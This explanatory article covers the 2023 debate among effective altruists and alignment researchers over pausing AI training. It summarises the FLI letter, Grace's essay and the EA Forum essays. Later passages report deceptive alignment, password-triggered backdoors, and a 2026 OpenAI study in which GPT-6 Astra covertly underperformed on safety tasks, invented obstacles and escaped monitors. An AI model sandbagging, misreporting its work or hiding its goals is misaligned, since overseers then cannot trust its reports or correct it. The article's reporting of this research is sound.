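# The 2023 debate over pausing AI among effective altruists and alignment researchers

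## The call for a six-month pause, March 2023

The 2023 AI pause debate was about whether companies and governments should temporarily stop training more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The participants were mostly people who already thought AI could cause a catastrophe but disagreed about whether stopping would help. The debate became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. In September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a series of essays on the question.

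Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think that preventing human extinction is among the most valuable things to work on, and that AI is one of the more likely causes of extinction. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers fear that some company will build a system more capable than any human before anyone solves this problem, and that people will then permanently lose control of the system.

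A pause, in this debate, means a halt to training models above some limit, while people keep using existing models. The limit usually applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nobody can predict a model's abilities from its design, so a ban on models that are "too capable" could take effect only after someone had built one. A developer does know beforehand roughly how much compute a training run will use, and most researchers regarded the total as a good proxy for a model's power, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Large training runs also need large buildings. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, said that very few companies produce the huge clusters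 of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and that the clusters draw so much power that an observer could detect them from space. He compared controlling them to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium.

A cap on compute would not slow the chip industry, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) explained in *Pause For Thought*, so computers would keep getting faster and cheaper while the largest training runs stayed capped. The unused room to scale up training that builds during a pause is called compute overhang, and it became a major issue in September. When the pause ended, companies could use all of it at once. One large jump would then replace a series of small steps in which engineers find and fix faults as they go.

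### Katja Grace's essay

For years, people who worried about AI tried to make it safe and to avoid speeding it up, but they showed little interest in slowing it down. In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out to change that with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She found it odd that her colleagues would spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She collected their reasons for not trying to slow AI down and went through them.

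Some argued that a valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Grace replied by listing technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. She noted that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list shows that restraint is common, but few of these technologies seemed likely to give the country that went ahead the kind of military or economic lead people expect from AI. The next objection centered on this point.

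If worried people slowed AI down, this objection ran, they would mainly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and someone worse would get there first. Grace answered with a set of simple games. In an ordinary arms race each of two sides decides whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other side has, worth ten, so building pays whatever the other side does. Grace then added a chance that, if anyone builds, both sides lose their ten units because the AI destroys them. At a chance of 50 per cent the average payoffs are these, with side A's first:

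| | B builds | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A holds off** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Side A now does best by copying side B. On the same figures, which Grace stressed she had made up, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and never the better choice if it is above 90. A bigger loss from extinction lowers the first threshold but not the second, because once B builds, A can no longer prevent the disaster by holding off. It therefore matters a lot whether each side can find out what the other is doing, and Grace thought holding off made most sense when combined with talking to the supposed opponent.

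Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case she gave unaligned AI only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and assumed that the rival put all its effort into speed. The cautious side still did best by working only on safety, even though this gave up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work would reach the rival. Grace called the models flawed, and they support only the limited claim that the case for racing is far from obvious.

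Many in the field also thought that campaigning for delay would betray their friends at the AI companies. Grace answered that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, so many of those researchers wanted caution themselves. Others complained that ignorant regulators would write bad rules, and she replied that bad rules would slow things down perfectly well. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for "a decent slow-down".

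Some colleagues argued that fast progress now was safer, because it would be smoother, or because safety research works best on advanced models and any delay should come late. Grace found these arguments plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and did not resolve them. She concluded that slowing AI was tentatively a good idea and certainly worth thinking about. Even so, the essay marks the point at which the idea became respectable in this circle. The people Grace thanked included Anthony Aguirre, who organised FLI's letter three months later, and Matthew Barnett and Zach Stein-Perlman, who both wrote for the September debate.

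### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. FLI called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", though FLI did not say who would verify it. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

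During the pause, labs and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit the labs' compliance. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, watermarks for machine-made content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

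FLI said in its FAQ that the request affected only the few developers able to train a model larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general or systems already on the market. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold, but gave no figure. It thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and it believed the labs would privately welcome a pause that also bound their competitors. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

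FLI also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It had set a minimum length for the pause and a demanding goal, but had not said what should happen if six months passed before anyone reached the goal.

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the letter. By 21 September, the total was more than 30,000, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Someone shared the letter online before its release, and pranksters added the names of a few people who had never signed.

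### Too little, or aimed at the wrong harms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did much to start the alignment field, refused to sign the letter. In an article in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none but fell far short of what the danger required. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth. He thought that making one safe could take thirty years or more, and that the first attempt had to succeed because nobody would survive a failure to try again.

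Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. He thought they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes added over the next two days, he denied proposing the use of nuclear weapons. He meant that states should carry out such a strike even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He granted that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

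Some readers on the EA Forum feared that the talk of airstrikes in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article would discredit the field, while others thought he had merely been frank about what it would mean to treat AI as seriously as nuclear weapons. His plan addressed two questions that the FLI letter had left open, how long a pause should last and what to do about countries that refuse, but few people were willing to accept the measures it required.

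Other critics thought that FLI had picked the wrong dangers. The first work the letter cited was a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", and its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. In a statement quoted by Fox Business in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the research institute DAIR summarised their view that the harms are already here and follow from what people and companies do with AI, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute likewise said that focusing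 on hypothetical risks drew attention away from enforcing rules now. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real concerns, "but not in the way the letter implies".

FLI replied that work on present harms did not compete with work on future ones, and pointed to its work on the European Union's AI Act. This reply addressed the charge of neglecting present harms better than the criticism of FLI's proposed remedy. A cap on the next generation of models would do nothing about biased or misleading systems already in use, which FLI had expressly excluded from the proposed pause.

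Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly said that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

### The six months pass

No lab announced a pause. When the six months ended in September, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that AI development was "still charging ahead". Gizmodo (2023) reported that it had sped up, with OpenAI offering newer models and Meta and Amazon moving resources into AI. If Altman's remark was accurate, OpenAI may have spent part of the six months doing what FLI had asked, but only because its next large run was not ready. That would not have been a pause in FLI's sense, because OpenAI made no verifiable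 commitment and its competitors were free to continue.

On 30 May, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their companies kept developing AI anyway, which counts against Grace's guess that convincing lab leaders would slow development. Tegmark attributed the companies' conduct to competition, which he called "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*.

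Tegmark still judged the letter a success. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should go on at full speed. Senate hearings, polls showing public support for slowing down, and a British AI safety summit planned for November were evidence of success by that measure. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with the developers they needed to win over.

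### The debate on the EA Forum

On 8 September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a series of essays on whether to push for a pause. He thought the letter was unlikely to lead to one, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a strategy, and he saw many open questions. He modelled the format loosely on *Cato Unbound*, an online magazine in which several writers respond to one another on a single topic. The series would open with three essays on 16 September, followed by one a day. Participants would comment on each other's work, other Forum users could post replies, and Alexander would write a summary at the end.

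West listed eleven participants, who took part as individuals. The index that the EA Forum keeps under the title *AI Pause Debate (2023)* has essays from nine of them:

| Participant | Affiliation in West's list | Essay posted |
|---|---|---|
| David Manheim | ALTER | 16 September; a second on 22 September |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI | 16 September |
| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy | 16 September |
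| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts | 17 September |
| Rob Bensinger | MIRI | 18 September |
| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI | 19 September |
| Holly Elmore | AI pause advocate | 20 September |
| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | 21 September |
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab | 25 September |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | None listed |
| Anonymous professor | Not given | None listed |

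Alexander wrote in his summary of 10 October that all the participants took the danger seriously, but that none defended the plain six-month pause FLI had asked for. He also found that most of them posted an essay and did not join the discussion afterwards. The main argument took place in the comments under Belrose's essay, which opposed a pause and drew 167 replies, more than any other piece in the index.

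## The September 2023 essays: what to pause, for how long, and who would enforce it

The people who wrote for the EA Forum's debate meant different things by a pause. Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, sorted their positions into five groups:

| Position | What would happen | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop now, for six months or some other fixed time | Nobody |
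| Surgical pause | Leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over rivals allows | The anonymous researcher at an AI lab |
| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until governments have a regulator able to check new models | Manheim, Larsen |
| Total stop | Every country stops for as long as governments can enforce it, perhaps decades | Bensinger, Elmore |
| No pause | Development continues at its present rate | Belrose |

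FLI's letter was a compromise between different positions, and Alexander thought the many participants who had signed it did so to support one of those positions. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so a six-month pause might delay nothing. A surgical pause would make better use of the time. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China was two years behind, they could stop for almost two years and still finish first. Alexander admitted that people might not know when companies had reached that point, or how long their lead was.

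Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope are hard to place in the table because they wrote mainly about what restrictions on AI might become after governments imposed them.

### A regulator with the power to stop training

David Manheim began *What's in a Pause?* (2023) by ruling out an immediate, temporary pause, because nobody could monitor or enforce one. He suspected that companies would only pretend to observe a voluntary six-month pause, continuing their work and delaying releases slightly. He also rejected a halt by a single company or country, because outsiders would have no good reason to trust it and the least responsible developers would gain from it. He therefore wanted an agreement among countries and international corporations.

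Under this agreement, people would keep using existing systems, and academics would keep studying them. Regulators would sort new models into three tiers, much as the EU's AI Act does for applications of AI. They would ban models with unacceptable risks, require approval for high-risk models, and let developers release low-risk ones. Manheim left the boundaries between the tiers to negotiation. A ban on a dangerous type of model would have no end date, but regulators could relax it once safety experts agreed that such models were safe.

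Manheim wanted countries to act before they reached the agreement. They should make developers and users register any model larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and report its training data, its expected capabilities and the precautions against misuse. They should also start enforcing laws that people were already using AI to break, such as those against market manipulation. Finally, each country should immediately pass a law, taking effect in 2025, that would prohibit training or deploying any model larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. If governments had not created that body by 2025, the law would ban all such models, whereas slow negotiations usually leave developers free to continue.

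A commenter objected that Manheim had mixed up two kinds of harm. Manheim's evidence of present danger included a specialised model that could design chemical weapons, and a pause on large language models would not affect that model. Manheim replied that governments needed to track compute in both cases. His reply answers only part of the objection, because a small specialised model may use too little compute for anyone to notice.

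Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy described what the regulator might look like in the United States. He put the chance of AI capable of catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20 per cent. He was not calling for a pause in September 2023 either, but he wanted the government to be able to monitor developers and stop them before such AI could be built. A federal agency would license the most advanced models, quickly approve plainly safe ones such as weather-forecasting systems, and track large computing clusters. In an emergency it could halt development across the country, subject to confirmation by the President and eventually Congress. Larsen thought regulation could start in the United States because it led the field and because Western countries and their allies controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy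 Agency would later set standards for national regulators.

Larsen wanted to cap the computing power anyone could hold without monitoring. The cap would have to stay below the amount needed to build dangerous AI, which he estimated was falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year as training methods improved. At that rate, the cap would have to fall almost 10,000-fold in ten years. A rule that affected only a few data centres at first would eventually reach much smaller machines.

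Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts commented that the effects of this policy would depend "tremendously" on how well the regulator distinguished safe training runs from dangerous ones. Larsen accepted that the agency might be incompetent or fall under the industry's influence, and proposed rules on conflicts of interest and public reporting. Alexander expected regulators to err towards caution. The US Food and Drug Administration mostly keeps unsafe medicines off the market, he wrote, but its slow approvals cause hundreds of thousands of deaths. He thought people who feared extinction might accept that kind of obstruction for AI. The trade-off is much worse if a model can deceive its examiners, because the public would then endure the delay without getting the safety.

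### Bensinger's case for stopping for decades

Rob Bensinger of MIRI also wanted a multilateral pause, but a much longer one than Manheim did. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he wrote that researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe, and that they would have very little time to learn once it existed, because it would spread and cause human extinction. He wanted governments to enforce a global pause for several decades while researchers built up the alignment field and found less opaque ways of making AI. He added that as AI methods improved, governments might later have to ban even models trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

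Bensinger was more hopeful than Manheim about voluntary action. If Google DeepMind gave a detailed public account of suspending frontier work, he could easily become 75 per cent confident that the account was true, though not 95 per cent. He thought a halt by all the leading companies might allow years to negotiate a treaty. He also did not worry that a halt would help less careful companies. He argued that a careful company might build smarter-than-human AI without destroying the world but could not safely use it to stop others from building their own, so it would do just as much good by shutting down.

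He also called a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea", though far from sufficient. Of those in the debate, he came closest to defending FLI's request, and Manheim described him as a partial exception to the claim that nobody wanted such a pause.

Manheim challenged Bensinger on this in the comments, arguing that during a pause with a known end date, companies would keep collecting data, improving their methods and building data centres, then combine all of this in larger models. He argued that they would invest less if a regulator might refuse to let them train those models at all. Bensinger replied that if smarter-than-human AI was three years away, nobody would solve alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or sudden. He argued that even six extra months would give governments another chance to act, and that one pause would make a longer one easier to propose.

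Manheim illustrated this assumption with made-up figures. If humanity had a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI after three uninterrupted years, but only a 10 per cent chance after a two-year pause and a rushed eighteen months, the pause would be a mistake. It would make sense only to someone almost certain that the three years would end in disaster, and Manheim did not see how anyone could be that sure. Bensinger's support for short pauses does depend on extreme pessimism. His case for a long pause depends on it less, since someone who thought alignment would probably take decades could accept that case.

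MIRI has since put more emphasis on building the means to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers judged that only one of the paths they considered, "Off Switch and Halt", avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They urged the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. Manheim and Larsen had recommended much the same sequence in 2023.

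### How a temporary pause might never end

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI examined the opposite danger in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He put the chance that society would impose an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He counted a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions kept advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years beyond the date expected without regulation and had no fixed, predictable end, even if they did not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems able to do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent thinking. The estimate covers every way such restrictions might arise, so it is not the probability that a six-month pause would become indefinite.

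Barnett saw three ways an indefinite pause could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody could build AI in practice. He noted that building a nuclear power station was legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity had barely changed since 1990.

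He also gave examples of short pauses. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and he counted the 2014 US moratorium on "gain of function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous, as another. By contrast, the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963. The examples show that either outcome is possible, but they are too few and too different to support a figure for AI.

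Barnett's better argument was that a pause could be hard to end. If governments required proof of safety, he doubted that developers could provide it within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Governments might also hesitate to lift a long pause for fear of a sudden jump in capability, and people worried about their jobs could campaign to keep the restrictions.

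Manheim answered that he wanted a review process, not a halt to all AI, and compared it to approving a building's plans and later inspecting the finished building. Nobody yet knew how much time safety research would need, so it seemed foolhardy to him not to build a stop button, and he thought it would be too late to build one once it was needed. Barnett said he had no objection to sensible rules against dangerous AI. But he pointed out that tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a moratorium, which ordinarily means that nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends.

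The two men were closer on policy than this exchange suggests, but Manheim also wanted restrictions to continue indefinitely on systems that were not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If Barnett was right about how hard it would be to prove safety, Manheim's review process could lead to the indefinite pause that Barnett feared. The pause would be much shorter if the regulator accepted good test results, as a building inspector does.

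### Whether countries would keep to an agreement

Barnett compared a long pause to the fight against tax havens. Governments as a group want a high minimum tax on capital, but any country with a lower rate attracts money from the rest, so havens have survived repeated attempts to get rid of them. He thought the reward for breaking an agreement on AI would be much larger, because AI could do the work of an enormous number of people and the country that built it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concluded that a lasting pause would probably need a world government, and that countries might have to go to war to create one.

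The comparison overlooks that a country can become a tax haven by changing its laws, but in 2023 it needed scarce chips to train a frontier model. Manheim made a similar point about Iran, Russia and North Korea, none of which produced advanced chips or was close to the frontier. He thought export controls and monitoring could hold them back for years, and that a moratorium among the leading powers would give them less reason to try to keep up.

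Gerald Monroe, a commenter in several of the discussions, thought a pause was impossible because many countries had built nuclear weapons. He asked whether anyone had ever paused a technology even 1 per cent as useful. Countries had given up CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, but they had substitutes. Nuclear power had cheaper alternatives, and genetic engineering of humans took too long to pay off. Another commenter offered the example of trials in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. One list of paused technologies put the value of such trials at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, more than the combined worth of the three biggest AI labs at the time. Monroe replied that vaccine makers collect only a fraction of the value they create, and that no country could use a vaccine to overthrow a rival's government.

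Manheim drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. Treaties had limited the great powers' arsenals, and fewer countries had the bomb than would have had it without international cooperation. He also cited the bans on CFCs and human cloning as successes. He and Monroe judged success by different standards. The nuclear treaties reduced the number of weapons, but the great powers never gave them up. A treaty that only delayed AI would satisfy people who want more time for research, but people who expect the first superhuman AI to kill everyone need a treaty that nobody breaks.

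Advocates of a treaty still rely on these precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research institute FAR.AI, cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the treaty that phased out CFCs as evidence that countries know how to regulate dangerous technologies. It also cautioned that an agreement to halt superintelligence would not be a normal treaty. Alexander argued that doubts about whether China would sign were a poor reason not to negotiate, because the United States could start talks and sign only if enough other countries agreed.

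### Cheap computing and the police state

Control over chips would matter less as training became cheaper. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level, it would fall back to the old level after about three and a half halvings, or roughly 7 to 10 years.

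Better training methods would shorten this further. Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision had halved every nine months. If the same were true of frontier AI, the two trends together would cancel the elevenfold price rise in about two years. Both calculations assume that the ban would not slow progress. That is doubtful, because chipmakers invest in new factories based on the sales they expect. A ban that kept a large part of the industry from growing could last considerably longer.

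Still, Barnett expected the cost to keep falling. He reasoned from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. After that, people could copy the model cheaply. To prevent this, governments would have to stop researchers from discovering and sharing better methods, which would mean policing ordinary speech. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He quoted an imagined example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and officials watch for suspicious behaviour.

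He would accept even this if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that. Nora Belrose added a note to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) citing Barnett's essay. She thought a global pause was probably not achievable, and that if it were, the institutions needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny.

Stein-Perlman thought that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that a campaign for a pause would hardly raise the risk. He thought people would end the pause rather than accept a police state. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that states had grown larger and more powerful over two centuries. These facts make it easy to imagine a repressive government in any one country, but they do much less to explain why rival governments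 would surrender their independence to a single world authority in order to ban AI.

Alexander agreed with Stein-Perlman. He argued that global treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or because they do not work, and gave the Kyoto climate agreement as an example. He thought the public might support a ban on AI, but not once it affected their laptops. Manheim also expected any treaty to fall short of its most extreme goals, and thought countries would drop it if it kept them from building AI they all considered beneficial.

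Alexander was less sure that a long pause needed a police state. He wrote that California had effectively banned new housing without one, which would have surprised people a century earlier. Barnett replied by email that the US Supreme Court had upheld zoning in 1926, and that people at the time had feared such an expansion of government power. He also pointed out that a housing ban can have exceptions, while a ban on AI fails if someone can train the model in Switzerland. Alexander conceded that excessive regulation might slow AI for decades, and thought this more likely than a global police state. The housing example weakens Barnett's claim about the police state but lends some support to his estimate, because it shows how governments can block something for decades without deciding to.

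A delay of decades would also have drawbacks. Barnett argued that AI could make people enormously richer and speed up cures for ageing and disease. Bostrom had calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because of all the people who might live in the far future. Barnett replied that this treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation millions of years from now would be as valuable to us as one we could build soon. He asked why, if human values survive such long changes so well, we should worry so much about giving AI the right ones. Alexander shared some of Barnett's concern about delay. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought there was a better than even chance of extinction or severe decline within a century if nobody ever built it.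 He supported carefully designed short pauses for that reason.

### Who would gain power

Quintin Pope of Oregon State University worried more about concentrated power than about AI escaping control. He expected AI to be easier to control than people, since developers choose its training and can test it in millions of situations. Governments, companies and rich individuals could therefore buy loyal, intelligent labour directly. Dictatorships could use the same technology to read nearly everything their citizens wrote.

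Pope did not oppose all pauses. He thought a pause that bound every leading company equally would let smaller competitors catch up and spread power more widely. If it bound only half of them, the others would pull further ahead. He was more troubled by approval panels with wide discretion. People would fight for control of a panel that could block any use of AI it disliked, and the panel would lose its purpose if it declared the alignment problem solved. He wanted regulators to decide only on narrow safety grounds, using the most objective measurements available.

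This conflicts with what Manheim and Larsen wanted. Both expected fixed rules to go out of date quickly, so they wanted regulators to have the discretion to change them, which Pope feared. Barnett suggested a more modest alternative, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems, but said he could not judge either without the details.

### What changed Manheim's mind

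Manheim reviewed the arguments in his second essay, *How Could A Moratorium Fail?*, which Alexander quoted in *Pause For Thought*. He was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters of a pause had never proposed, and in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* he had told Belrose that her target was a straw man. A later EA Forum post, *Deconfusing Pauses*, tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing between a long moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, and slower development, which could come from ordinary regulation without a global agreement.

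Some of the objections changed his mind. Monroe convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than his comparison with nuclear weapons had implied, but not that it was nearly impossible. Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that a crude pause for a fixed period was more likely than he had thought. He agreed with Barnett rather than Bensinger about how much harm such a pause could do. He still did not believe that countries would keep a policy indefinitely after agreeing that it no longer served a purpose.

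Belrose had convinced Manheim that the participants disagreed mostly about what would happen, and much less about what they valued. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while most of the pessimists seemed willing to accept evidence that a particular system was safe. Manheim found this heartening because he expected such evidence to keep arriving.

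## The September 2023 essays: would a pause have lowered the risk or raised it?

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, made the fullest case that a pause would raise the risk. She thought supporters of a pause had the burden of proof and should defend the kind governments would actually impose, not an ideal one. She expected alignment research to stall during a pause and AI to advance abruptly when it ended.

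### Doing alignment research on GPT-4

Belrose thought alignment would work like other engineering, where people almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt and have to watch it misbehave, fix it and try again. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She did not count jailbreaks (tricks for getting harmful answers out of a model) as alignment failures, because people can fool a well-meaning human too.

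As evidence, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They produced theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments. By her account, MIRI later admitted that its efforts had failed, and most researchers now considered Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games" irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to cause another "winter" like this.

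The comparison is weak, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study during a pause in 2023. They also hadn't caught up with the models that already existed. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's essay for the debate, *How to think about slowing AI*, noted that people trying to work out what happens inside neural networks were still studying models the size of GPT-2 or smaller.

### White boxes and deceptive models

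Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. Nobody can observe or edit most of what goes on in a human brain, so parents rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and even these work fairly well. A neural network is a "white box", because engineers can read and change every number in it. They train it by gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly calculates which small change to each number would most improve the network's score and makes those changes. Belrose argued that a secret plan to kill people could hardly survive this process, because the plan would not improve the score and gradient descent favours the simplest network that scores well.

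Commenters replied that a model might behave well because it had the goals its developers intended, or because it had other goals and was behaving well as a strategy until it could safely pursue them. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. Both kinds of model would look the same in training. Belrose expected training to produce the first kind because it was simpler. Her critics replied that training rewards planning, and that a model good at planning may treat power as useful for almost any goal. Neither side could measure which kind training was more likely to produce.

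Engineers can have access to every number in a model and still not know what the numbers mean. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the example of a developer training a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password, and then to act against its user. He thought a buyer would find it very hard to be sure that a model had no such password.

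Later results partly support each side. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Good conduct learned in one setting had carried over to another, as Belrose would have predicted. But when the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, the model's test scores improved while its results in separate audits did not. This fits her critics' warning that good behaviour in training might be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

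OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) is worse news for her. The company gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks. This gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Astra seems to have had ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would often have been right. The result shows that training can make hidden misbehaviour worse, though it is not evidence of a plan to seize power.

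METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Belrose's cycle of trial and correction starts with someone noticing a fault, and METR and OpenAI both found weaknesses in that step.

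Researchers limited to GPT-4 could not have discovered Astra's behaviour, since even GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap. Developers could apply Kutasov and colleagues' method, training on stories and ethical advice, to a GPT-4-level model, although that model might not have misbehaved in the same way to begin with. On this small sample, a pause would have delayed the discovery of new faults more than the invention of remedies. Belrose would consider that delay a serious drawback. A supporter of a pause could answer that finding these faults is not urgent if nobody has built the models that have them.

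### Who and what a pause would miss

Belrose assumed that some countries would refuse to join a pause, because each stood to gain wealth and military power by continuing to develop AI. In the countries that did join, she expected illegal labs to rent computers abroad and the least cautious researchers to work remotely for foreign companies. Legal labs would look for loopholes, such as building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used those parameters more efficiently. Safety researchers might need official permission for their experiments. As the other countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow.

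*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation in which antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, made a similar case. A nuclear weapon is of little use unless other countries know about it, whereas an AI can be useful every day in secret. Antra doubted that a training ban could last more than three or four years before somebody broke it. The estimate was a guess in a casual discussion, but the difference between the two technologies is real and weakens the comparison with nuclear treaties that Manheim and others relied on.

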